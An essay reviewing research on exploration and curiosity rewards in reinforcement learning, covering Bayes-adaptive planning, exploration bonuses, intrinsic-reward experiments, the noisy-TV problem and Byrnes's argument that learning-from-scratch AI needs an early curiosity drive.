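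Curiosity rewards do not reliably solve the problem either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proposes judging an agent's experience by how well it can replace the experience the agent would have had by behaving differently, which is a reasonable measure of how ready the agent is for unknown purposes. In a simple environment from the paper, an agent can earn the maximum from a count bonus, a prediction-error reward or an information-gain reward and still gather less useful experience, by this measure, than it could have. The paper also gives conditions under which the standard rewards succeed, so a designer who wants an agent to be ready for unforeseen uses has to check those conditions, much as a planner has to check its prior.

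## The case for curiosity as a built-in reward

The case for planning assumes that an agent can work out what a discovery would be worth. Few real agents can, and proponents of built-in curiosity argue that a reward for learning can replace the calculation these bounded agents are unable to do, while requiring little computation itself.

### Why the full calculation is out of reach

A Bayes-adaptive planner has to value every state of knowledge it might reach, as well as every physical position, and even a tiny world allows a great many states of knowledge. Suppose a world has five states and two actions, and any state can follow any other. Each step then has ten possible combinations of action and next state, so a twenty-step plan has to cover 10<sup>20</sup> histories. The planner can merge histories that produce the same table of transition counts, but as many as 10<sup>17</sup> tables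 may remain.

Kolter and Ng (2009) explain in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* that an agent's beliefs have more dimensions in worlds with more states and actions, so the standard ways of solving the equation soon become unusable. They mention an exception for worlds with a single state, such as a row of levers. The statistician John Gittins found an exact method for these worlds, which gives each lever a score that includes the value of learning about it. The method does not extend to worlds where actions lead from one state to another.

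Most planners therefore take shortcuts. A natural one is to value a single trial as if the agent would learn nothing afterwards. Suppose lever A always pays 0.7, and lever B is again untried. One success would raise B's mean only to 2/3, so the one-step value of trying B is zero, and an agent using this shortcut will never pull B.

Two successes, however, would raise B's mean to 3/4. One plan is to pull B once, pull it again only after a success, and stay with it only after a second success. The first pull gives up 0.2. The second pull, which happens half the time, gives up another 1/30, so the trials give up 13/60 on average. Two successes in a row have a chance of 1/3 and add 0.05 to every later pull, an average gain of 1/60 per pull. The plan therefore gains more than it gives up, on average, if more than 13 pulls remain after the two trials.

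An agent that could also abandon B after a later disappointment would need only nine. To find this out, it would have to work backwards through every pattern of successes and failures in eleven pulls, which is easy for two levers but impractical in a large world. The upper limit from *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* is easier to compute, but it overestimates the value of trying B. Learning B's exact chance of paying would add 0.045 per pull, so by that test a first trial might be worthwhile with only five pulls to follow.

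The one-step shortcut, which values each piece of information separately, fails whenever facts are useful only in combination. For example, half the code to a safe will not open it, so an agent using this shortcut will not look for either half.

### A bonus in place of the calculation

Kolter and Ng's own answer is an algorithm that plans as if its beliefs would never change, and makes up for this with a payment for trying unfamiliar actions. It chooses the action that maximises

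$$\tilde V_H(b,s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\frac{\beta}{1+\alpha_0(s,a)}+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid b,s,a)\,\tilde V_{H-1}(b,s')\Big]$$

Here $b$ is the agent's current belief, $H$ is the number of steps it plans ahead, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The count $\alpha_0$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, plus the imaginary trials that represent its prior. The same belief $b$ appears on both sides of the equation, so this is an ordinary planning problem that standard methods can solve.

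With $\beta$ at 0.9, this agent chooses well between lever B and the 0.7 lever, A. Lever B starts with two imaginary trials, so its bonus is 0.9/3, or 0.3. Adding this to the expected 0.5 gives B a score of 0.8, so the agent pulls it. After a failure, B scores only 0.56 and the agent goes back to A. After a success, B scores 0.89 and the agent pulls it again. If the second pull fails, B's score drops to 0.68 and the agent returns to A. These are the choices in the two-trial plan, and the agent made them without considering what it might believe later. But it would also pull B if only one pull remained, whereas a planner that calculated the value of information would pull A, because it could not use anything it learned from B.

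The bonus also comes with a guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has already made $\alpha_0$ trials, one more observation can change its predicted probabilities by at most $2/(1+\alpha_0)$ in total. This limits how much the observation can improve its later choices, and with $\beta = 2H^2$ the bonus is always large enough to cover the improvement. The agent therefore never values a position below what a Bayes-optimal planner would expect from it, and its optimism fades as the counts grow. From this Kolter and Ng proved that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the agent comes within $\epsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal value on all but

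$$O\!\left(\frac{|S||A|H^6}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{|S||A|}{\delta}\right)$$

steps, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

This result is important because the number of poor steps grows polynomially rather than exponentially, but it does not guarantee quick learning. With five states, two actions, a horizon of 20 steps and a tolerance of 1, the fraction in the formula is already 640 million.

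Kolter and Ng also proved that a bonus that shrinks this fast can make the agent settle permanently on the wrong lever. In their example, one lever gives a fixed reward, and the other gives a slightly higher reward on average but is unpredictable. With a probability above 0.15, an unlucky run makes the agent give up the better lever. A Bayes-optimal planner, which the bonus is meant to imitate, can make the same mistake.

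*EUBRL* extends this work. Its designers worried that early estimates of the task reward are unreliable, so adding a bonus to them can pass the errors on to the whole plan. They use a weighted average instead:

$$r = (1-u)\,\bar r + u\,\mathcal{E}$$

where $\bar r$ is the estimated task reward, $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the agent still has to learn about the action, and $u$ is that same uncertainty as a fraction of its maximum. At first the agent works almost entirely for information, and as it learns it turns to the task. For a broad class of priors, the designers proved that its total losses, and the number of steps on which it does badly, are close to the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee.

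They also compared planners with and without a bonus in two standard tests, running each test 500 times for 1,000 steps. Chain is a noisy world of five states with its reward at one end. The planner without a bonus collected an average reward of 3,078 there, while the two with a bonus, Kolter and Ng's method and EUBRL, collected 3,430 and 3,473. In Loop, where one of two circuits pays twice as much as the other, the averages were 233, 386 and 395, in the same order. Like the caterpillar that never checks the bush, a planner without a bonus can miss rewards because it doesn't explore enough.

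BEETLE, a 2006 method that tries to account for its own future learning when it plans, scored only 1,754 in Chain, about half as much as the methods with a bonus. A rough solution to the right equation can evidently be worse than a good solution to a cruder one, although this result comes from one old method in one small environment.

EUBRL's bonus depends on the agent's beliefs, so it can fail when those beliefs are wrong. In a two-lever example constructed in the EUBRL paper, the agent starts with a confident but wrong prior. It sees little left to learn, so its bonus is too small to make it check, and it is likely to keep choosing the worse lever indefinitely.

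### The short-sighted bird

An agent may be limited by things other than the size of the equation it has to solve. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) separated the designer's goal from the goal given to the agent, and looked for the agent goal that would best serve the designer. They suspected that the two goals would differ for a limited agent.

The first experiment simulates a bird in a grid of three rows and three columns. Walls turn the rows into dead-end corridors, and there is a worm at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can see the whole grid, learns a model of how its actions work, and plans a fixed number of steps ahead, from 0 to 9. The next worm can be up to eight steps away. If the bird's plans are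 too short to reach it, all its actions look equally good and it moves at random.

Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a second reward for doing things it had not done recently:

$$R = \beta_E\,\phi_E + \beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

The term $\phi_E$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The second term is 0 if the bird repeats an action immediately and 0.9 if it repeats it after ten steps. For each planning depth, they searched for the best weights $\beta_E$ and $\beta_c$, then tested them in 200 runs of 200,000 steps each.

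At depth 0 the bird cannot plan, so no reward makes any difference. At depth 8 and above it can always plan a path to the worm, and no reward does better than the designer's. The extra reward is most useful at the depths in between, where it makes the bird search systematically. In some cases it helped as much as planning at least two steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent would never need a goal different from its designer's, and that such rewards become less useful as better agents become available. A defender of pure planning could agree with all of this and add that planners keep improving.

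In the second experiment the bird can plan as far ahead as it likes but sees a worm only when standing on it. It also has no memory of which corridors it has checked since its last meal. The average numbers of worms per step were:

| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Planner rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 |
| Planner with the best added reward | 0.0745 |
| Planner that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

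When the planning bird was rewarded only for eating, it found fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random. This is probably because it kept returning to where it last ate, although the next worm always appeared somewhere else. With the best added reward, it found about 14,900 worms. The best weights were 0.989 for novelty and 0.147 for food, so this bird mainly seeks novelty and finds food along the way.

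The planner that tracked the worm's possible positions found about 23,000 worms with no curiosity reward, as the case for planning would lead us to expect. With the curiosity reward, an agent whose model could not represent its own uncertainty reached roughly two thirds of that performance. The reward required little computation from the bird itself, but finding the right weights meant simulating many birds. Sorg and colleagues also built the grid to expose the limits they were studying.

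### Why evolution would choose such rewards

Evolution can be seen as carrying out a search of this kind on a vast scale. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, make the comparison exact. They begin with an agent that learns from rewards, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function, which scores its life by reproductive success or something similar. The optimal reward function is the one that produces the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it:

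$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{environment}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{life}\,\mid\, r}\,[\text{fitness}]$$

Under this formula, the best reward need not resemble fitness. An animal that felt rewarded only by surviving offspring would receive almost no guidance in its first months. Rewards for eating, playing and exploring arrive much sooner, and evolution can favour them if those activities tended to lead to offspring in the environments where the animal's ancestors lived. On this account, curiosity evolved because it helped animals reproduce, but an animal explores because it finds exploring rewarding in itself. Singh and colleagues think the evidence from animals supports an inborn motive to explore over a habit learned by association with food.

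They also conclude that there is no sharp line between curiosity and hunger. Both are stand-ins for reproductive success, and they differ in how directly they lead to it. This weakens the complaint that curiosity rewards make an agent value something other than the real goal, since a reward for sugar does the same.

But the best reward function depends on the agent as well as the environment. If evolution gave animals curiosity because they plan badly and live where food is hard to find, the result supports building curiosity into machines with similar limits. It doesn't show what a machine that plans well would need. It also isn't independent support for the bird experiments, since Sorg, Singh and Lewis co-wrote both papers.

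### Curiosity as a correction

Lidayan and colleagues offer a more general account of when such rewards help. They divide the value of an agent's position into two parts:

$$V^*(s,h)=V_I(s,h)+V_O(s,h)$$

Here $V_I$ is the value of information, the gain from what the agent has learned so far. $V_O$ is the value of opportunity, the return the agent could have expected from the same physical state with its initial beliefs. $V_O$ is high near a known goal and low at the edge of an icy cliff.

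A perfect planner would correctly judge both the value of information and the opportunities and dangers it faces. Most learning algorithms misjudge at least one of these, and Lidayan and colleagues show that an algorithm's expected loss is the sum of the losses at each moment when its estimates lead it to a worse action. An extra reward helps if it changes the agent's choice at those moments. Rewards based on prediction error, visit counts or information gain correct for ignoring the value of information. A reward for being near the goal corrects for underrating an opportunity, and a penalty for surprise corrects for underrating a danger.

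The same built-in reward can help in one setting and harm in another. A penalty for surprise is sensible where unpredictable places are dangerous, but in a safe world it can leave a robot staring at a wall instead of exploring. Some agents may even need a reward for exploring *less*. Lidayan and colleagues trained agents to choose between two levers, with ten pulls in total. Before training, the agents tried both levers too often, and encouraging them to stay with the first lever that produced a reward helped them learn faster.

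On this view, the value of information is the standard, and curiosity is a correction for agents that misjudge it. This is a more modest role than curiosity's strongest advocates want. The correction is also hard to design, because the designer has to know whether the agent overestimates or underestimates the value of information.

### Information as a goal in its own right

Some researchers give information a more fundamental place. Active inference, the approach from neuroscience that Kandemir and Çelikok tested, comes from the free energy principle, which *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) describes as the idea that agents should minimise surprise in what they observe. An animal does this when it keeps its body temperature within the range it needs. The idea sounds like the opposite of curiosity, but an agent that wants to avoid surprises later has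 reason to resolve its uncertainty now. In active inference it therefore chooses the plan $\pi$ with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p^{*}(o)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{information gain}\big]$$

Here $p^{*}(o)$ is high for observations $o$ that the agent prefers. Information gain is part of the planning objective, so the agent can plan several steps ahead to obtain it, and supporters can say they derived the term from a principle rather than adding it by hand. By the definitions used so far, the term is still a curiosity reward, because the agent values information whether or not it can use it.

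The formula also sets how much information is worth relative to everything else. Suppose a payment of 1 from a lever is worth one nat. Looking one pull ahead, the agent scores the untried lever B at 0.5 for the expected payment plus 0.19 for information, and prefers it to a lever that always pays 0.6. If a payment of 1 is worth two nats instead, B scores 1.19 and the other lever scores 1.2, so the agent chooses the other lever. A planner that used the value of information would make the same choice in both cases, because doubling all rewards also doubles the value of information. Active inference therefore depends on someone setting the strength of the preferences correctly.

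*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* favours theories in which an animal's overall objective is to keep moving, exploring or learning, and it drinks so that it can continue. The review argues that an animal that only maximised food and water would settle into a few fixed routines, whereas real animals remain active after they have eaten. That argument holds for an agent in a familiar, unchanging world, but a planner that is still uncertain, or expects the world to change, has instrumental reasons to vary its behaviour. Varied behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether exploration is an animal's objective or a means to food and water.

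Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, argue that agents should never explore for the sake of reward. Everyone finds the trade-off intractable, they say, because exploration and exploitation share one objective. They separate the two. Their agent has one set of values for reward and another for information, and at each moment it pursues whichever is larger. In the simplified version that they tested, it seeks reward if

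$$R_{t-1}\ge E_{t-1}-\eta$$

and explores otherwise. $R_{t-1}$ is the last reward, $E_{t-1}$ is the value of the last piece of information, and $\eta$ is a threshold for boredom, which stops the agent from pursuing trivial discoveries forever. When it explores, it takes the action with the most to teach and makes no random choices.

Peterson and Verstynen measure the value of information by how much an observation changes the agent's memory, whether or not the information is useful or even true. They accept that fictions and disinformation have positive value by this measure, and point out that people do seek them.

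In simulations, the curious agent did at least as well as the alternatives, which included learners that explore for reward and learners that add a bonus to the reward. The tasks ranged from four levers, one of which gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent, to 121 levers with a complicated pattern of rewards. Most of the improvements were small, but the curious agent did much better in a task where the best lever became worse over the first 20 trials before recovering. The other strategies did little better than chance in that task because early rewards led them away from the right choice. The curious agent was also much less sensitive to badly chosen settings, and it reached the maximum reward sooner in a foraging task on a 20-by-20 grid.

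The deceptive task supports separating the goals, since misleading rewards cannot discourage an agent from exploring if it does not explore for reward. But Peterson and Verstynen concede that they have replaced an unsolved problem with a related one that they can solve. Their rule is optimal for an agent that values information and reward equally, an equality they assume as a conjecture. This assumption brings back the problem of setting an exchange rate between information and reward, because multiplying every reward by ten would make the same agent explore less. They also have to tune the boredom threshold for a given environment because they cannot yet derive the right one.

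### Knowledge before it is needed

The philosopher Jennifer Nagel thinks curiosity aims at truth. In *Natural curiosity* (2023), she first grants her opponents' main point, that agents can acquire knowledge without being curious. Her example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself for a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It gained superhuman knowledge of the game as a by-product of trying to win. Chess suits an incurious learner because the whole board is visible and the result arrives within a few dozen moves.

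Animals rarely get quick feedback. They see only a small part of their surroundings, and food or a mate may come only after a long sequence of actions. Nagel illustrates the difficulty with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player searches a labyrinth for keys and tools. Random play reaches the first reward about once in 500,000 attempts. An average human scores around 4,700 points, while MuZero, a 2020 successor to AlphaZero that plans with a learned model, scored nothing after a million rounds of training. Curiosity-driven agents did well, some without any reward for points.

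MuZero is a good example of a strong planner that failed because it lacked curiosity. It planned ahead for rewards but had never encountered any. However, its failure does not test planning that accounts for the agent's own future learning. A planner with a sensible prior about video games would expect a key to open something.

Nagel argues that animals need curiosity because their brains cannot easily connect an action with a reward that comes much later. Remembering old rewards for longer would make them slow to notice that the world had changed. Curiosity gets around this by rewarding an animal at the moment of discovery. The animal learns lasting features of its surroundings, such as the layout of a burrow, and can later combine what it has learned when it needs to eat or escape.

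In Nagel's account, the immediate reward is surprise. Learning corrects the animal's expectations and so makes it less surprised, while curiosity sends it to places where its expectations will fail again. The animal learns faster because the two work against each other. Nagel compares surprise to the signals behind thirst. Cells in the forebrain respond to the concentration of ions, but thirst serves to keep the whole body supplied with water. Surprise likewise marks a gain in knowledge but is not itself that gain, and an illusion can surprise the animal without adding to its knowledge.

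This is a strong argument that curiosity helps creatures that remember cause and effect only briefly. It also applies to machines that learn the same way, but much less to machines that can keep a full record of their actions and reason about distant consequences.

### The noisy television

The best-known objection to curiosity rewards also comes from the gap between surprise and knowledge. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains it by distinguishing epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks as it gathers data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and does not shrink. A reward for prediction error increases with both kinds, so an agent can keep watching television static, whether the television is already on or the agent produces the noise itself with a remote control.

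Nagel reports that the Intrinsic Curiosity Module avoids the simplest traps. It learns to describe the world by predicting which action led from one state to the next, so it ignores details unrelated to the agent's actions, such as leaves moving in a breeze. An agent using it can still get stuck changing channels with a TV remote, because its own action causes the surprise. Nagel adds that people sometimes get stuck in the same way.

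A better curiosity reward can make a large difference. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested several in a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, which the agent could learn, and the other half showed unlearnable noise. Averaged over five runs, the agent's remaining error on the learnable half was 7.11 with the first of two curiosity rewards that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 and 2.94 with the second.

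One remedy is to pay for learning progress, the improvement in the model's prediction of an observation after the model has learned from it:

$$r_t=\log p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},\theta_t)-\log p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},\theta_{t-1})$$

where $\theta_{t-1}$ and $\theta_t$ are the model's settings before and after the update. Static earns nothing, because studying it doesn't improve the prediction. In practice progress is awkward to measure. If a robot simply compares its recent errors with its earlier ones, Nagel notes, it will appear to make great progress by turning from windblown leaves to a blank wall. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) identifies a difficulty for models that learn from the material in front of them without changing their internal settings. The formula requires the updated model to predict an observation it has already seen, and in general such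 a model's prediction errors cannot supply this.

Information gain is the more principled reply. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under certain conditions, the reward for information gain falls to zero as the agent learns how its world works, even if the world remains noisy. A prediction-error reward has no such guarantee. The paper also gives a practical way to estimate the gain before acting. The agent trains several models and compares the uncertainty of their combined forecast with the average uncertainty of the separate forecasts:

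$$\text{expected gain}=H\Big[\tfrac1M\sum_{m}p_m(s')\Big]-\tfrac1M\sum_{m}H\big[p_m(s')\big]$$

If all $M$ models assign a coin an even chance of landing heads, the two terms are equal and the agent gets no reward for tossing it. If half of them predict heads with certainty and half predict tails with certainty, a toss would show which half is right, and the agent gets the maximum reward.

This reply requires the agent's prior to give non-negligible probability to a world very close to the real one, and the proof assumes a simple form of noise. The reward may also fade slowly. The proven rate is $n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the number of observations, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the agent's input and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the world behaves. With $\alpha$ at 2, bringing this bound down to a tenth takes about a thousand observations in two dimensions and about a trillion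 in twenty. An agent that chooses its observations well may do better. Exact updating also takes too much computation for large neural networks, and a small set of models used to approximate it may disagree about noise simply because they were trained on too little of it.

These limits matter most for the agents that curiosity rewards are supposed to help. If an agent's model is too small to represent how leaves move, the real world lies outside its prior and the guarantee no longer applies. A bounded planner has a similar problem. If it mistakes static for a code, it will overestimate the value of watching, but it will watch only if it expects to use the code for something else.

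## The case for a curiosity reward only early in training

A planner can judge a discovery's value only as well as its model allows, and at the start of training it hardly has a model. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a post he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes argues that a system that learns from scratch therefore needs a curiosity drive early in training. He thinks its designers can probably turn the drive off later.

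Byrnes imagines an AI that knows a lot about the world and itself and is trying to invent a better solar cell. It may seek out new information and surprises as if it were innately curious, because it has learned from experience that this is a good way to invent solar cells. Byrnes calls this "a learned metacognitive heuristic", a rule about how to think that the AI keeps because it works. In an online discussion, he gave an example from his own life: he has sometimes read an extremely boring book, even though his curiosity pulled him away from it, because it would help him do something he badly wanted to do.

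A system that has just started learning can't reason like this. It knows nothing about solar cells or about itself, and it has had no chance to find out that surprises are useful. Byrnes thinks the innate Steering Subsystem must point it in the right directions until it learns this.

### The argument premise by premise

The argument has four premises:

1. To work out what a piece of knowledge is worth, an agent needs a model of the world and a prior over what it might find.
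2. A system that learns from scratch begins without a usable model or prior.
3. Something innate must make it explore until it has them, and a curiosity reward is the obvious candidate.
4. Once the system knows enough, it can judge for itself what is worth finding out, so it no longer needs the reward.

An agent needs a model and a prior to use the formula for the value of information. The agent with the two levers could calculate the value of a trial only because its designer had supplied both.

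Every learner, even a new one, has a prior of a sort, since its design makes some conclusions easier to reach than others, but it may be unable to plan with that prior. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, met this problem when they built DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its world from scratch. With random initial settings, its networks could predict large rewards that did not exist, which delayed learning. The researchers therefore made the agent begin by predicting no reward for anything. Under those predictions, the best choice is worth 0 with or without an observation, so a planner that relied on the formula would assign no value to looking at anything.

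A designer could instead give the agent a prior that allows for rewards in unfamiliar places, and a Bayes-adaptive planner would then explore from the first step. This would remove the need for a curiosity reward, but only because the designer had built in knowledge. Evolution has less freedom to do this. As Byrnes explains, the genome can't encode in advance which neurons in the cortex will come to represent a given pattern, so it can't easily encode beliefs about that pattern. It can more easily specify a reward. Engineers don't have the same restriction, so the premise that something innate must fill the gap is stronger for brains than for machines.

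### Could random action fill the gap?

An agent without a curiosity reward might act at random until it found something good. Whether this works depends on how far a mistake sets the agent back. Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after 20 correct presses in a row. The agent can see how many correct presses it has made, and a wrong press sends it back to the beginning. An agent that presses at random needs about 2.1 million presses on average. If a wrong press undid only the last correct one, the average would be 420.

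A curiosity reward makes the unforgiving lock easy to open. A planner that remembers what each press did and gets a reward for trying new ones needs at most 230 presses. It tries one button at each stage and, if that sends it back to the beginning, returns to the same stage and tries the other. But the designer could also help by rewarding progress. If the lock paid a small reward after every fifth correct press, an agent that repeated whatever had earned a reward and otherwise pressed at random would open it after about 1,200 presses on average.

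DreamerV3 provides a much harder test. It has no reward for novelty or learning, only a small incentive to vary its actions. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) confirms that, by default, DreamerV3 explores without considering how uncertain its model is. Hafner and colleagues trained ten copies to look for diamonds in the video game Minecraft, and all ten found at least one within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time. However, the agents also received rewards for 12 milestones, from collecting a log to finding a diamond. Even at the end of training, they obtained diamonds in only 0.4 per cent of episodes.

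In *Montezuma's Revenge*, DreamerV3 scored 1,852 points, less than half the human score. In *Pitfall*, another game with rare rewards, it scored 0 against a human's 6,464. Random variation can therefore get a learner started in some difficult worlds, especially if the designer places rewards along the way. Random variation is much less promising for general intelligence, because nobody could list all the milestones to reward in advance.

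Evolution seems to have used both methods. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* points out that the brain rewards play and exploration as well as food and warmth.

Byrnes expects that a vast search over reward functions, like evolution's, would produce agents with a curiosity reward. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) ran a very small search of this kind in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agents learned from scratch in two grid worlds where they had to find a key and open a locked door. Besides the task reward, they could earn rewards for causing any change, for entering states they had rarely visited and for being near the goal. Four evolutionary algorithms searched for the best way to vary the weights of these three extra rewards during training, and scored each schedule only by how well the trained agent did the task.

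All the evolved schedules gave novelty the largest weight at the start, as Byrnes would expect. In both worlds, the schedule with the best average result later shifted its emphasis from novelty to nearness to the goal. But agents with only the task reward also did fairly well:

| Training reward | Harder world | Easier world |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Best evolved schedule | 0.744 | 0.902 |

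In the harder world, three of the four schedules still gave novelty the largest weight at the end. But the novelty reward shrinks with every visit to a state, whatever its weight, so this is weaker evidence for permanent curiosity than it appears. In the easier world, two schedules that kept novelty dominant averaged 0.266, and seven of the ten agents trained on each earned nothing. The differences between the best schedules and the task reward alone are small for ten training runs, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did not test them for statistical significance. The agents were model-free, so the experiment shows what helps a learner get started, but not whether a planner could later do without that help.

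### Starting from a trained model

A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that designers could avoid the blank start by putting an already trained model at the centre of the Learning Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem could then point to concepts the model already has. For example, a language model playing a text-based game might have goals from the beginning, so its designers would not need to reward curiosity.

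Byrnes replied that his own version of this idea is *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, a proposal from 2023. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with broad abilities like a person's. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* describes the method as evoking a set of representations in a learning subsystem and using them to set its weights. Byrnes explains in *My AGI safety research* (2025) that the aim is to directly change what the AGI wants, for instance so that it wants to invent a better solar cell. One difficulty discussed in the plan is telling whether the designers have found the intended concept or only something like a person talking about it.

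On this reply, a trained model could be the starting point, but the reply is mainly about how to give a knowledgeable system a goal. It leaves open whether the system needed a curiosity drive to become knowledgeable. Recorded experience can supply at least some of that knowledge. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a later agent, Dreamer 4, that learned to predict Minecraft from recordings of people playing it and then practised inside its own predictions. Obtaining diamonds in the game takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do so without interacting with the game during training.

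Dreamer 4 did not need a curiosity reward because people had already explored the game. It learned a model from recordings of their play, which it could use to plan. It could not learn about parts of the game that the recordings never showed, except what could be inferred from the parts they did show. Silver and colleagues emphasised this limit of recorded data.

Written knowledge can also help an agent that learns from scratch. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) added a language model's advice to a new agent's observations and let the agent learn when to ignore it. In three simple environments, the advice helped more on harder tasks.

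Byrnes can accept all of this, because his claim concerns systems that begin with no knowledge. But his claim then matters less for designers who start from a trained model. They may be able to omit the curiosity reward entirely if the model's knowledge covers the task well enough to guide the agent's search for information.

### Curiosity about what?

Byrnes doubts that curiosity is enough even for a system that learns from scratch, because a curiosity drive by itself has no direction. He imagines an AI that spends eternity running Rule 110 in its head and finding deeper and deeper patterns. Rule 110 is a simple procedure that repeatedly switches each cell in a row on or off according to its own state and those of its neighbours, and it produces very complicated results. The AI might equally become absorbed in the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology.

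Unlike the static on the noisy television, Rule 110 has patterns that a bounded agent can keep discovering and may get better at predicting. An ideal reasoner that knew the rule would gain no information from running it, because the rule implies every result. A bounded agent cannot work out all the implications at once, so a reward for improved predictions could continue for a very long time.

Byrnes therefore suggests adding an innate drive to attend to things such as people, language and technology. He cites evidence that the human brainstem directs newborns' attention to faces and speech. He thinks a similar drive would be relatively easy to build into a machine, since existing software can tell whether a sound is human speech, and an occasional mistake would do no harm. Like the curiosity reward, this drive might be needed only early in training.

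Designers can also use a language model to direct curiosity. *PriorZero* (2026) describes earlier work in which a language model proposed meaningful subgoals and the agent received an exploration reward for pursuing them. This method relies on the language model's knowledge, so it doesn't help explain how a mind could begin without knowledge. By contrast, a drive to attend to speech needs only a crude detector, which the genome could specify.

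An innate drive to attend to certain things also weakens the case that a curiosity drive is essential. If an infant explores partly because faces and voices attract its attention, it might learn a good deal even if its general curiosity is weak. Byrnes is more tentative than his summary of the argument suggests. His table of innate ingredients that general intelligence needs has question marks beside both drives.

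### Does the gap close?

The prediction that a capable system can do without the reward is the most uncertain part of the argument. In an online exchange with Byrnes, a commenter objected that situations change, and that an AI without curiosity trying to save someone from a burning house might not notice a fire hose or feel the floor getting hot.

Byrnes answered with an analogy to chess. AlphaZero plays very well without an innate drive to protect its queen, although someone might insist that a chess program needs one because habits learned in one situation could fail in another. It learned from experience that losing the queen is usually bad, and it can calculate the consequences in a particular position. Byrnes argues that an AI can likewise learn when to look for new information, and that a sufficiently intelligent and self-aware AI would notice if it was updating its decisions too little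 and correct this.

The analogy shows that a behaviour can be extremely useful without being an innate goal. A fixed drive to protect the queen could even make a program play worse, by discouraging it from sacrificing the queen to win. But chess makes the lesson easy to learn, because a program that carelessly loses its queen will often lose the game soon afterwards and can learn from the mistake. An agent that fails to investigate something may never find out what it missed. It can still learn from the records of other agents or people, so Byrnes's answer is more convincing for a system that knows a lot of history than for one that knows only its own successes.

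Before removing the curiosity reward, a designer would have to make sure that the agent had learned how exploration helps it achieve its goals, as well as how the world works. In the lock example, suppose the designer switches off the curiosity reward after 100 presses. By then the planner will have found at least the first 12 correct presses and will have a perfect model of that part of the lock. But it will never have received a task reward, so it will have no reason to continue unless it also knows that opening a lock usually leads to something useful. Byrnes's solar-cell inventor has this kind of knowledge, because it has seen that surprises lead to better solar cells.

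Designers often reduce the reward on a schedule. The agent in *DreamSAC* (2026) gets a novelty bonus at first because its world model starts out random, and the bonus shrinks over a period that the designers set for each environment, generally longer where the physics is more complex. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends letting such rewards fade, since a lasting bonus may lead the agent away from the best behaviour.

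Experiments with language models suggest that a great deal of knowledge does not make such a bonus useless. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CURIO*, trained models of three sizes on open mathematical problems and a task in biology. A small network tried to predict how the language model's internal state would change with each piece of text, and the model received a bonus for being unpredictable when it departed from its most likely choice. The weight of the bonus in training round $\tau$ was

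$$\eta_\tau=\eta_0\max\left(\alpha,\tfrac12\left[1+\cos(\pi\tau/E)\right]\right)$$

where $E$ is the total number of rounds, $\eta_0$ is the starting weight and $\alpha$ is the fraction of it below which the weight never falls.

The models with the bonus did better than models trained on the task reward alone on five of the six mathematical problems and scored about the same on the sixth. On a problem about Hadamard matrices, which are grids of 1s and −1s with special properties, the largest model benefited most. It improved by 18.3 per cent, against 4.1 and 3.4 per cent for the two smaller models, though it should have benefited least if knowledge closed the gap. Many of the other improvements were tiny, however, and the averages come from only three runs. On some tasks, the largest starting weight that Feng and colleagues tried gave worse results than no bonus.

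Other work is consistent with this. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) found that deliberately seeking varied answers usually worked better than random sampling. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that task rewards alone did not teach language-model agents to explore well.

These results count against a simple version of the view, in which broad knowledge alone makes a curiosity reward unnecessary. They are less damaging to Byrnes's version, which requires a system that can reflect on its own methods. In *CURIO*, the training method strongly favoured whatever was already scoring well, and the bonus may have corrected this bias rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. The bonus's weight never reached zero, so the experiment did not show what happens when designers remove the reward completely.

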